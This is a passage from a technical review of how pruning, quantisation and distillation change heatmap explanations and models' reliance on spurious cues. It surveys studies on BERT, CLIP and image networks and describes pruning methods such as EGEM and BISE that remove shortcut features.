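The LIME maps of EfficientNet-B0 overlap barely more than two unrelated maps would (0.11). Rabbi and colleagues cite Kerkouri and colleagues (2024), who also found this network highly sensitive to quantisation, so the difference between architectures is probably real. Its size is uncertain because Rabbi and colleagues report no second LIME run on the same full-precision network. DenseNet161's 0.987 shows that their LIME maps can be repeatable, but a network with less confident predictions may give noisier maps.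 For one picture in their study, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.54 at 8 bits, close to a tie between the two labels.

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that quantisation can substantially alter how a network reaches its decisions, but also that it does not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. The second rests on removal tests, in which the quantised networks' maps did about as well as the originals, and EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM maps did slightly better at 8 bits. But two different maps can both pass these tests if, for example, one highlights a bicycle's wheel and the other its frame, and each part is good evidence for a bicycle. To help show whether the two networks rely on the same features, researchers could hide the regions that the original network's map ranks highest, show the picture to the quantised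 network, and check whether its confidence falls as much as when they use its own map.

For text, a heatmap assigns relevance to words or parts of words. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and used LIME and a related method to explain the models' answers on eight datasets. The more layers they removed, the less the most important words overlapped with those from before pruning. They also measured faithfulness as the average drop in a model's confidence after deleting the highest-ranked words, and found that faithfulness often fell while accuracy stayed about the same.

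The changes were sometimes erratic. Removing one layer from Llama-3 8B barely changed its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, from 82.1% to 82.0%, but the average loss of confidence fell from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, the loss of confidence rose back to 0.342. It seems unlikely that the model stopped relying on its evidence and then started again as more layers were removed.

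Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that lower confidence can also reduce the measure without any change in reliance. Suppose deleting the key words lowers a dense model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 and a pruned model's from 0.6 to 0.4. Both lose a third of their confidence, but the measure is 0.3 for the dense model and 0.2 for the pruned one. Agreement between the explanations and the words that people had marked as relevant stayed fairly stable, so a reader judging the explanations by eye might not have noticed any change.

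### Why the studies disagree

A made-up example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a horse covers 30% of a picture and a tag covers 1%. The dense model's score is split evenly between the horse and the tag, while the pruned model relies only on the tag. Relevance is uniform within each region.

| Measure | Dense model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Score lost after hiding the hottest 1% | 50% | 100% |
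| Cosine similarity to the dense map | 1 | 0.98 |
| Hottest point on the horse? | No | No |
| AUC against the horse's outline | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The pruned model now relies only on the tag. Its map is more concentrated and does better in the removal test, so it has improved by the standards of the two studies by Suwal and colleagues. Only the AUC shows the switch. The cosine hardly changes because the few very hot pixels in the tag dominate it, and point accuracy does not reflect the switch because the hottest point was already on the tag before pruning.

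*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) examined how well individual units inside a network match concepts people recognise, instead of comparing heatmaps. It found that pruning did not make ResNet-50 less interpretable by this measure until accuracy began to fall, which happened with fewer than about 17% of the weights left. A unit that responds to horses can survive pruning even if the output no longer depends on it.

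The experiments also differ in ways that affect how likely heavy damage is. The studies that reported tidier maps used light or moderate pruning, often 10 to 30%, whereas Park and colleagues removed about 97% of the weights on PASCAL VOC. They also note that most ImageNet pictures show one object in the centre, so a pruned network can do well by responding to the middle of the picture. PASCAL VOC pictures often show several objects, so relevance can more easily fall in the wrong place. Whether moderate pruning is safe remains unsettled, because none of these studies planted a cue and followed it through compression.

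### A changed map with unchanged reliance

Two networks can respond identically to every picture and still have different maps. The small network used earlier to explain LRP had two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(2s + t) and h2 = ReLU(−s + 3t), and a score of h1 + 2·h2, where s stands for the horse's shape and t for the tag. Suppose an engineer deletes the connection from the shape to h2, and fine-tuning then changes the remaining weights to these:

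- h1 = ReLU(2s − 2t)
- h2 = ReLU(3.5t)

The score is still h1 + 2·h2, and it is still 0 for an empty picture, 2 for an untagged horse, and 7 for either a tag alone or a tagged horse. But the positive-only LRP map of a tagged horse changes. The dense network's map assigned 2 points to the shape and 5 to the tag. In the pruned network, h1 is zero, so all 7 points go through h2 to the tag.

Removing the tag lowers the score by 5 points in both networks, and removing the shape does not lower it in either. But the heatmaps show the tag's share rising from 71% to 100% after pruning, so anyone comparing only the maps would wrongly conclude that pruning had made the model worse. The basic LRP rule would have given 0 and 7 both before and after pruning, so whether the map changes depends on the rule.

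Real networks can behave in a similar way. Suwal and colleagues describe an experiment by Tan (2024), who deleted the least important neurons from trained networks without fine-tuning. The predictions stayed the same, but the explanations could collapse.

Zhang compared changes in the heatmaps with changes inside the network. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a class circuit, a small set of internal activations that reproduces the model's decisions about that class when all other activations are held at their averages. These circuits contain much of what the model needs to recognize a class. Pruning 70% of the weights without fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the class "American alligator" from 92% to 48%, and restoring only the deleted weights inside that class's circuit brought it back to 92%. Circuits were slightly larger in pruned and fine-tuned models than in the dense model (15.8%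 of the activations instead of 15.0%). Across classes, the change in circuit size was not clearly related to the change in any heatmap score (the strongest correlation was 0.15). Circuit size doesn't show which features the model uses for a class, so the heatmap changes may still reflect some other change inside the network.

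## Testing whether a compressed model leans more on spurious cues

We can determine whether a compressed model relies more on a spurious cue than the dense model did by changing the cue and counting how many of each model's answers change. This test doesn't require heatmaps, and comparing heatmaps cannot settle the question.

### The direct test

Suppose a model sorts pictures into horses and cars, and the pictures in each class usually carry a different photographer's tag. An engineer makes three versions of every test picture: one with its own class's tag, one with no tag, and one with the other class's tag. The dense and compressed models then classify all three versions. The figures below are made up.

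| Model | Tag agrees with label | No tag | Tag misleads | Agrees minus misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 96% | 93% | 88% | 8 points |
| Compressed model C | 90% | 87% | 82% | 8 points |
| Compressed model D | 97% | 88% | 70% | 27 points |

Model C is worse at everything, but it relies on the tag no more than the dense model. Model D relies on the tag much more, yet it would score highest of the three on an ordinary test set in which the tags agree with the labels.

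All three versions show the same horse, so only the tag or flaws in the editing can explain the gap. Few published tests have this advantage. Most compare accuracy on an ordinary test set with accuracy on a separate set where the cue fails, and the examples in the second set may be harder for other reasons. A compressed model that has become worse at hard examples would then show a wider gap even if its reliance on the cue had not changed.

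### Compressed versions of BERT

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test on the language model BERT in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. In one task, MNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. It can often predict correctly by checking whether the sentences share words. HANS, a set of 30,000 synthetic sentence pairs, includes many where this shortcut fails. For example, "the dog chased the cat" does not follow from "the dog was chased by the cat", although it uses only words from that sentence.

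For each model, the researchers computed the relative drop in accuracy from the ordinary set to the set where shortcuts fail:

Δ = (A_ordinary − A_shortcut fails) / A_ordinary

The relative bias is the compressed model's Δ divided by BERT's. BERT scored 84.2% on MNLI and 59.8% on HANS, so its Δ is 24.4 / 84.2 = 0.290. With 20% of the weights pruned, the scores were 84.4% and 55.5%, so Δ is 28.9 / 84.4 = 0.342. The relative bias is therefore 0.342 / 0.290 = 1.18, so Δ grew by 18% while the MNLI score rose slightly.

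| Model | MNLI | HANS | Relative bias on MNLI | Average relative bias over three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% pruned | 84.4% | 55.5% | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| 40% pruned | 84.0% | 54.7% | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 60% pruned | 83.4% | 52.8% | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| 70% pruned | 81.8% | 52.2% | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 28 of 144 attention heads removed (three versions) | 84.0–84.2% | 53.7–55.5% | 1.17–1.25 | – |
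| DistilBERT (distilled) | 82.3% | 51.2% | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| MiniLM (distilled) | 83.1% | 51.4% | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| First 6 layers of BERT, no distillation | 80.8% | 51.6% | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 6-layer model trained from scratch | 81.6% | 52.2% | 1.23 | 1.13 |

Every compressed model did worse than BERT on HANS, but BERT itself was only 9.8 points above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Pruning 20% of the weights removed 4.3 of those points, or 44%, which sounds much worse than a relative bias of 1.18. The relative bias dips at 70% pruning because HANS accuracy was already close to 50% and had little room left to fall, while MNLI accuracy dropped by 1.6 points, which narrowed the gap between the two. A lower relative bias therefore doesn't always mean a model relies less on shortcuts.

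HANS accuracy near 50% is also ambiguous. Word overlap suggests the right answer for half of its pairs, so a model scores about 50% whether it always follows the shortcut or guesses. Results from QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, are more convincing. The PAWS test sets for this task contain pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. BERT got only 34.7% of the 677 pairs in one PAWS set right, which is worse than chance, so something in the pairs was misleading it. As Du and colleagues pruned more of the weights, accuracy fell steadily to 30.7%. If pruning had only damaged the model generally, accuracy should have moved towards 50%, so this looks like an increase in reliance on the shortcut. On the other PAWS set, which has 8,000 pairs, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 45.4%. The effect is small, however, and the relative bias on QQP and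 on a fact-checking task called FEVER never rose above 1.07 in the pruned models.

The distilled models were the most biased on MNLI, and Du and colleagues conclude that the compression process plays a significant role. This is doubtful, because the undistilled models in the last two rows of the table have an average relative bias almost as high. They are the same size as the distilled models, with 66 million parameters to BERT's 109 million, so small size may account for most of the effect. Small differences between rows may also be due to chance, since the three versions with 28 heads removed differ by 1.8 points on HANS.

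The researchers also split the ordinary MNLI examples into easy ones, which a shortcut can solve, and hard ones. The accuracy gap between them grew from 16.1 points at 40% pruning to 22.7 points at 85%. They then used pruning to find the hard examples, by measuring how much each example's error varied across five pruning levels and labelling those with high variance as hard. This agreed with the existing labels 82.8% of the time. An inspector who doesn't know the cue could use this method to choose which examples to look at.

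These are old, small models, and the results may not carry over to language models many times their size. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of Gemma 3, gives a reason for caution. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into separate features, to compare the model before and after pruning. After magnitude pruning of 30% of the weights, 76.0% of the rarest features survived, but only 14.6% of the most frequent ones did. This contradicts the idea that pruning erases whatever the network uses least. The study did not test reliance on any cue, and it found that a feature's survival did not predict its effect on the output.

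### The pictures that pruned networks get wrong

For image models, Hooker and colleagues looked for the individual pictures that pruning affects most. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each pruning level, then took each group's most common answer for each picture. A picture counts as a "pruning identified exemplar" if the pruned and unpruned groups' answers differ. At 90% pruning, 5,136 ImageNet test pictures, or about 10%, were pruning identified exemplars.

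Some of these changes have little to do with pruning. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 hardly alters a network, but the same comparison flagged 2,019 pictures for the 16-bit networks. It would probably flag a similar number without any compression, because the networks are nearly undecided about these pictures.

Even the dense networks got only 39.8% of the affected pictures right, compared with 76.8% of all test pictures. To find out why, the researchers asked 85 people to describe 1,230 pictures without knowing which ones pruning had affected.

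| What people noted | Answer changed with pruning | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59% | 40% |
| Fine distinction needed, such as rock crab or fiddler crab | 44% | 9% |
| Blur, added text, an artificial frame or no colour | 14% | 14% |

The category in the last row is the closest to the photographer's tag, and it shows no difference. This is only weak evidence that tags are not involved, because the category also includes blurred and black-and-white pictures. A network can also come to rely more on a tag without changing its prediction, as long as the tag agrees with the label.

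Hooker and colleagues then tested the networks on distorted pictures. At 90% pruning, the relative loss of accuracy compared with the dense networks was 40% for one kind of random noise but only 8% for changes in brightness. Pruned networks also did relatively worse on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. These results show that pruned networks are more fragile, but because random noise isn't tied to any particular wrong label, they don't show that pruned networks rely more on spurious cues, and a lower score on a difficult test set is poor evidence that they do.

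### Planted cues in face pictures

Planting a cue avoids this problem, because the experimenter can put it on the same share of test pictures with the label as without it. Iofinova and colleagues did this with yellow squares and grey pictures. They measured bias amplification, which is the share of faces with a square among those the network labels "smiling", minus the share among those that really are smiling. If 80% of the faces labelled "smiling" have a square but only half of the truly smiling faces do, bias amplification is 0.3.

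For "smiling" and "blond", 95% of the training pictures with the attribute had the cue, compared with 5% of the others. For "oval face" and "big nose", which are harder to recognise, the shares were 65% and 35%. With either split, the pruned networks amplified bias only slightly more than the dense ones.

In the 40-attribute networks, which had no planted cue, bias rose more clearly above 95% pruning, but accuracy barely changed. It was 90.4% for the dense networks, 91.3% at 95% pruning and 91.1% at 99.5%. The number of attributes a network was trained on affected bias as much as pruning did. For "oval face", a dense network trained on that attribute alone had a bias amplification of 0.15 with respect to gender, compared with 0.04 for a dense network trained on all 40. Pruning 99.5% of the weights raised bias in the 40-attribute networks to roughly the level of the dense single-attribute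 ones.

Part of the measured bias also came from the decision threshold. The pruned networks predicted rare attributes too seldom, and adjusting the threshold for each attribute almost eliminated the bias at up to 90% pruning. Adjusting a threshold doesn't change the network's features, so bias amplification can reflect the choice of threshold as well as the cues the network relies on. An engineer should therefore compare raw scores as well as final predictions before concluding that a pruned network uses different evidence.

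Bias amplification in the dense networks explained about 73% of the variation in bias at the highest pruning levels, so the attributes that were most biased before pruning tended to be the most biased afterwards. Average accuracy is a poor guide to bias after pruning. On a task in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious cue, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports that average accuracy changed little up to 70% pruning, while worst-group accuracy varied more. However, its pruning method was designed to reduce bias.

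### A sound teacher and a Clever Hans student

The largest effect comes from distillation. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, distilled large ImageNet networks into small ones that only had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the training pictures, using a different digit for each kind of bird, but chose the digits at random for the test pictures.

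The table shows the students' test accuracy. Guessing gives 20%. "Outputs only" is ordinary distillation, while SubDistill also matches the parts of the teacher's internal activations that matter for the task.

| Student | Method | No digits | Digits on half the pictures | Digits on all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet18 | Outputs only | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
| | SubDistill | 93.6% | 91.7% | 86.4% |
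| MobileNetV4 | Outputs only | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| | SubDistill | 96.8% | 92.7% | 66.9% |
| EfficientFormerV2 | Outputs only | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% |
| | SubDistill | 96.4% | 92.1% | 58.3% |

The teachers scored at least 97.2% in every condition, so they were not relying on the digits, but some of their students relied on them almost entirely. The digit always agreed with the bird in training, so a student could match the teacher's outputs by reading the digit alone. The control in the first column shows that the students were large enough to learn the birds. When only half of the pictures had digits, the MobileNetV4 student trained on outputs scored 62.7%. If it was still right on 90% of the pictures without a digit, it was right on only about 35% of those with one.

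Chormai and colleagues also made heatmaps by dividing each picture into 16 squares, replacing one square at a time and recording how far the score fell. They replaced the digit with another bird's digit and the other squares with a plain colour. Each value in these maps therefore measures the effect of changing the picture. For students trained only on outputs, with digits on all the training pictures, the corner with the digit received most of the relevance, while for the SubDistill student the bird did. The maps may somewhat overstate the corner's importance, because the new digit also counts as evidence for a different bird.

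SubDistill's advantage may be smaller in practice. The same researchers helped develop it, and they chose every method's settings using pictures with random digits. An engineer who didn't know about the cue couldn't do that. The finding that a sound teacher can produce a Clever Hans student doesn't depend on the comparison between methods. It also fits earlier work, since *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) cites five studies in which distillation lowered accuracy on minority groups.

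### Rounded weights

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, measured the effect of quantisation on CLIP and similar models. They used CounterAnimal, which has one set of animal pictures with natural backgrounds and another with counter-intuitive ones. They calculate the spurious gap in the same form as Δ in the BERT study, but compare models by subtracting the original model's gap from the quantised model's instead of dividing. If a model recognises 80% of animals on natural backgrounds and 60% on counter-intuitive ones, its gap is 25% (20/80), and an increase of 2.6 points makes it 27.6%.

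| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding after training | +2.6 | +2.8 | +12.5 |
| Further training with rounding | +1.6 | +2.1 | +9.1 |
| Rotating the activations first, with learned step sizes | −0.1 | +0.2 | +4.0 |

The values for the rotation method at 8 and 6 bits are not statistically significant. An engineer who stores weights in 8 bits can therefore expect simple rounding to increase reliance on backgrounds slightly, and may be able to avoid this by using the rotation method. At 4 bits, even the best method widened the gap.

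Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding obscures faint, detailed features, leaving the model to rely on coarse ones such as the background. The same quantised models became more robust to noise and blur, with an average relative gain of 8.9%, so a test of robustness to noise can't replace one that changes the cue.

### Removing patches instead of weights

Engineers can also speed up a vision transformer by having it process less of the picture. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026) tests methods that discard half of the 256 patches into which a CLIP model divides a picture. FastV keeps the patches that get the most attention in a middle layer, while text-guided pruning keeps those that best match a phrase such as "a photo of a bird".

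Across eight datasets, FastV raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 2.3% relative to the full model, while text-guided pruning cut it by 36.7%. The table gives worst-group accuracy on three of the datasets. UrbanCars shows cars against backgrounds that may not match them, and CelebA contains celebrity faces.

| Patches used | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 50.8% | 22.8% | 79.6% |
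| 128, chosen by FastV | 59.3% | 26.2% | 75.6% |
| 128, chosen by text | 18.5% | 20.0% | 74.0% |

Text-guided pruning fails on Waterbirds because water matches the phrase better than the bird does. Zawish and Davy call this spurious inversion. They attribute it to the captioned pictures CLIP learned from, in which birds vary a lot but the water behind them looks much the same, so CLIP associates water closely with the phrase. A method that keeps the best-matching patches then discards parts of the bird and keeps the water. Some of the loss is general damage, however, since text-guided pruning also lowered average accuracy over the eight datasets from 79.9% to 59.1%.

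They propose checking for inversion in advance by measuring how much better the background matches the phrase than the object does. If the background matches better, blanking it out before discarding patches should raise worst-group accuracy. Otherwise, blanking it out should lower that accuracy. This prediction was right for seven of the eight datasets (p = 0.035). But one of those seven was a tie, with worst-group accuracy at 0% both before and after. Without it, the prediction was right for six of seven (p = 0.063), which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Only three of the datasets have a stable link between background and label, so the averages over all eight are weak evidence about reliance on backgrounds. The network's weights also stay the same, so these results don't apply to weight pruning.

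### Large learning rates

Other evidence suggests that a network can be both compressible and robust to spurious cues. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at different learning rates (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights). The training data contained known cues, such as the colour of a digit, which usually matched its label. The researchers tested the networks on data where the cue no longer helped, deleted 10 to 90% of the neurons or filters, and measured what share of the accuracy remained. Networks trained at higher rates were more accurate without the help of the cue and kept more of that accuracy after pruning. The pattern held for several kinds of network, including a transformer trained on CelebA.

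They attribute the robustness to how errors add up. Large training steps quickly increase a network's scores, which makes its predictions more confident. Early in training, the network follows the cue, so it is right on examples that fit the cue and wrong on the exceptions. Suppose 5% of examples are exceptions, and the network favours the cue's answer by a score of u. The training error is log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) on a typical example and log(1 + eᵘ) on an exception. At u = 2, the exceptions make up 47% of the total error. At u = 6, they make up 99%, so they drive almost all of the changes to the weights.

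This is a reason to doubt that prunable networks must rely on shortcuts. It doesn't show that pruning is harmless, because the experiment compares networks trained in different ways and doesn't isolate how pruning changes any one network's reliance on the cue. A network can lose accuracy on this test because it relies more on the cue or because it has become worse at recognising the object. If a higher learning rate makes the dense model more robust, the pruned model has a better starting point.

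### Direction, size and a missing experiment

Ordinary compression has more often increased reliance on spurious cues than reduced it. Studies that changed or balanced the cue found the same pattern as those that used harder test sets, so test difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Exceptions include FastV on Waterbirds. *REST* (2023) also reports that sparse training improved accuracy on biased data, but it used a method designed for that purpose.

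The increase ranges from almost nothing to nearly complete reliance on the cue, and the percentage of weights removed does not predict it. BERT's gap widened at 20% pruning, while the face networks showed little change until about 95%. A better predictor may be whether the compressed model must relearn its features from biased data. The distilled students had to, and they changed most. Pruning starts with features the network already has, and *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) argues that when the training data are strongly biased, pruning tends to keep the weights for both the real feature and the cue. That would leave a Clever Hans predictor roughly as faulty as before, which fits the small changes in the experiment with yellow squares.

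A limited search found no study that took an image model known to rely on a spurious cue, pruned it in the ordinary way, and compared it before and after with both heatmaps and intervention tests. Several come close:

- Iofinova and colleagues planted cues and compared dense with pruned networks, but made no heatmaps. In their main experiments they also pruned the networks during the first training run instead of starting from a finished dense model.
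- Chormai and colleagues used heatmaps and changed the cue, but they distilled sound teachers.
- Barsbey and colleagues combined known cues, heatmaps and pruning, but used the heatmaps to study the effect of the learning rate, not of pruning.
- *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) switched off the 20 filters that responded most to a watermark in a Clever Hans model, which could still recognise safes without them. This was a deliberate removal of the cue's filters, not ordinary pruning.

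A researcher could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by adding a tag to different fractions of the horse pictures in a training set and training a dense network on each version. They would then prune each network to several levels, and fine-tune the pruned networks and an unpruned copy for the same length of time. Testing all of them on pictures with a correct tag, no tag or a misleading tag would show how pruning changed their reliance on the tag. Heatmaps of the same pictures would show whether an inspector could have seen that change without editing the pictures.

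## Pruning on purpose to remove a spurious cue

Pruning a network only to make it smaller may delete the weights for the spurious cue, the weights for the object or some of both. Other methods choose what to delete so that the network relies less on the cue. They differ mainly in what the user must provide, which ranges from some pictures without the cue to a label for the cue on every training picture and a second dataset in which the cue is unrelated to the class label.

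### When the cue is unknown and absent

Linhardt and colleagues propose explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM) for users whose pictures lack the spurious cue. The method preserves what the model does on those pictures and weakens everything else.

Consider the connection from neuron i to neuron j. In LRP and related methods, the relevance that flows back along it is roughly a·w·d, where a is the activation of neuron i, w is the weight and d summarises what happens in the layers above. EGEM replaces the old weight v with the w that minimises

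E[(a·w·d − a·v·d)² + λ(w·d)²]

where E is the average over the user's pictures. The first term penalises any change in relevance on those pictures. The second penalises sensitivity to neuron i, whether or not the neuron is active. If the neuron is silent in all the pictures, the first term is zero for every w, so the second pushes w to zero. If a and d are independent, d cancels and the solution is

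w = c·v, with c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

The factor c is the same for every connection that leaves neuron i, so the user can multiply the neuron's output by c instead of changing each weight.

Suppose λ = 0.1. A horse neuron that is often active, with E[a²] = 0.9, keeps 0.9/1.0 = 90% of its output. A tag neuron with E[a²] = 0.001 keeps 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If each neuron added 5 points to the score before pruning, the horse neuron now adds 4.5 and the tag neuron adds about 0.05. Because most factors are above zero, this "soft" pruning weakens neurons without making the network much smaller.

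The simplified rule no longer uses the heatmaps. They matter only when the user decides which pictures to accept, and mistakenly accepting pictures with the tag can preserve much of the tag neuron's output. If a fifth of the accepted pictures have a tag that gives the neuron an activation of 1, then E[a²] is about 0.2 and the neuron keeps 67% of its output.

EGEM also fails when the same neurons respond to the cue and the object. Suppose a horse raises the activations of two neurons by 1 each, while a tag raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. Both neurons are equally active on untagged pictures, so EGEM scales them equally and the tag still makes their activations differ. A variant called PCA-EGEM first finds the principal components of the activations, which are the directions in which they vary most, and applies the same rule to each direction. The untagged horse pictures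 vary only in the direction where both neurons rise together, so PCA-EGEM removes the difference between the neurons. The rest of the network then receives the same input for a tagged horse as for an untagged one.

### Accuracy with the cue, and the cost

The experimenters gave each method up to 700 correctly classified pictures per class, all without the cue. They then tested the networks on new pictures, first without the cue and then with it pasted onto every picture.

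- On handwritten digits with a three-pixel mark on 70% of the 8s in training, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every digit had the mark. EGEM and PCA-EGEM almost closed the gap, though they lost up to 4% of accuracy on clean digits.
- On skin lesions with coloured patches, PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy with the patch by more than 10 points. It did not remove the effect completely.
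- For ImageNet cartons with a watermark and a web address, PCA-EGEM was the most robust method in two of three tests.
- For mountain bikes in a grey frame, no method helped. The frame had little effect on the original network, so the damage from the correction may have outweighed the benefit.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the clean lesion pictures left accuracy on pictures with the patch almost unchanged. One reason is that training changes a neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to its activation, so if a patch neuron is inactive, its outgoing weights don't change.

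The clearest figures come from a language model that rates film reviews. The experimenters added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of its positive training reviews.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Accuracy with the sentence added to every review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| After PCA-EGEM | 90.1% | 88.8% |

The original model's performance had fallen to chance. The cue did not develop when the experimenters used "But that's just my opinion" instead, probably because the model splits "unrefined" into pieces, one of which is "fine".

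The user must choose how strongly to prune without being able to measure the benefit. Linhardt and colleagues suggest the strongest setting that lowers accuracy on held-out clean pictures by no more than 1 to 5%, and they used 5% in these tests. The 5% limit was too loose for the digits, where a setting with no loss on the held-out pictures would have removed the cue's effect without lowering accuracy.

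EGEM can't distinguish a spurious cue from a valid feature that happens to be rare in the user's pictures. Suppose 2% of them show a horse from behind, and a neuron that detects this view activates at 1 for those pictures and 0 for the rest. The neuron's E[a²] is 0.02, so with λ = 0.1 EGEM keeps only 17% of its output. A larger and more varied set of pictures usually reduces this damage.

Linhardt and colleagues trained a classifier to detect blond hair in pictures of celebrity faces. To correct it, they gave PCA-EGEM 200 pictures of each class in which at least 75% of the relevance lay around the hair. The corrected classifier found more of the blond people among men and among people with neckties or goatees. Heatmaps suggested that the original classifier had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. They confirmed this by covering the bottom of each picture with an image of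 a wall, which also raised recall in those groups.

Recall fell for people in hats and for blurred pictures. The hair is hard to see in both, so the original model had probably relied on weaker evidence such as makeup, and PCA-EGEM removed that reliance. This is a loss if the task is to retrieve every blond person from an archive, but not if the classifier is meant to judge by hair alone.

### Relevance as the pruning criterion

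Another approach is to delete the neurons or filters that receive the least relevance. Linhardt and colleagues contrast their soft rule with a method by Yeom and colleagues (2021) that uses explanations to delete parts of a network. Unlike ranking by weight size, ranking by relevance accounts for how active a neuron is. But if the pictures used for the ranking contain the cue, the neurons that detect it may get the highest scores and be kept.

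The two-neuron network from the explanation of LRP shows how the choice of images affects which neuron is pruned. Its neurons are h1 = ReLU(2s + t) and h2 = ReLU(−s + 3t), where s is the horse's shape and t is the tag, and its score is h1 + 2·h2. For a tagged horse, h1 has a relevance of 3 and h2 has 4. For an untagged horse, h1 has 2 and h2 has 0. An engineer who prunes the less relevant neuron will therefore delete h1 if the ranking uses tagged horses and h2 if it uses untagged ones.

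| Picture | Whole network | Only h2 left (ranked on tagged horses) | Only h1 left (ranked on untagged horses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged horse | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Untagged horse | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tagged car | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Untagged car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the network that keeps h1 classifies all four pictures correctly, although the tag still adds a point to its score. In the network that keeps h2, only the tag raises the score, and a horse's shape lowers it. Across a set of tagged and untagged horse pictures, h2 has a higher average relevance than h1 when more than two-thirds of the pictures are tagged.

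An engineer who knows the cue can reverse the procedure and delete the neurons that respond most to it, as in the earlier experiment that switched off 20 watermark filters. If the cue is unknown, the engineer should at least rank the neurons on pictures from where the model will be used, since the tag may be rarer there.

### Learning what to keep from the exceptions

Some methods learn a mask, which is a list of the parts to keep, by testing which choice gives the best answers on training data. This fails if the data nearly always contain the cue. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* explains why with a simple linear classifier. One input always gives the right label, and each of many spurious inputs agrees with the label with probability p. The training error has an upper limit that falls as the following quantity rises:

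π_real + (2p − 1) Σ α_i π_i

Here π_real and π_i are the probabilities of keeping the weights for the real feature and for spurious input i, and α_i is the size of the spurious weight relative to the real one. At p = 0.95, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.9, so keeping a spurious weight seems almost as useful as keeping an equally large weight for the real feature. At p = 0.5, the factor is zero, so keeping a spurious weight brings no benefit. The result is a limit on the error of a linear model, so it explains the tendency but does not prove that a deep network will behave the same way.

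The remedy is to make exceptions, such as horses without tags, count more. The contrastive method finds likely exceptions without any labels for the cue. It trains a second network that exaggerates the easy pattern, and treats the pictures this network gets wrong as exceptions. It then learns a mask for the main network, counting the exceptions more heavily and favoring masks that make the network represent them like typical pictures of the same class. Finally, it fine-tunes the remaining weights.

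Accuracy on balanced test data rose from 62.4% to 93.4% for coloured digits whose colour matched the label in all but 0.5% of the training pictures. A similar method that learned its mask without emphasising exceptions reached 61.0%. For recognising blond hair in the celebrity pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.3%, while average accuracy fell from 97.8% to 94.5%.

The method also retrains the network with more weight on the exceptions, which accounts for part of this improvement. Retraining alone raised worst-group accuracy on the hair task to 67.9%, so pruning added about 11 points. In a similar comparison on coloured digits, retraining alone raised accuracy from 43.1% to 79.3%, and adding pruning raised it to 88.0%.

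The second network doesn't have to find the exceptions reliably. In a set of face pictures, it missed more than two-thirds of the exceptions, and only 31% of the pictures it selected were exceptions. Accuracy on exceptions in the test set still rose from 52.3% to 60.4%.

### When the training pictures have cue labels

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, use cue labels to find a better network inside a trained one. Their method, Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), freezes all the original weights and gives each neuron or filter a number m. If m is negative, the method removes that part. It learns these numbers by minimising

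J = L_r(ŷ, y) + γ·I(b̂, b)

The first term, L_r, is the error in predicting the label y, with exceptions weighted more heavily. For ten classes and a cue that agrees with the label 99% of the time, a typical picture has a weight of about 0.1 and an exception has a weight of 90. Exceptions then make up 90% of the total weight, the same share as if the cue were random.

For the second term, an extra classifier predicts the cue b from the output of the masked layers. The mutual information I(b̂, b) measures how much its predictions b̂ reveal about the cue, and γ sets how strongly the method penalises this. The extra classifier keeps training as the mask changes, so a mask can't succeed by working only against an outdated version of the classifier.

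The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets, except for the comments, where it shows worst-group accuracy.

| Task and cue | Original | BISE | BISE, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, background colour (agrees 99%) | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Digits, background colour (agrees 99.7%) | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| Small photographs, type of distortion (agrees 95%) | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
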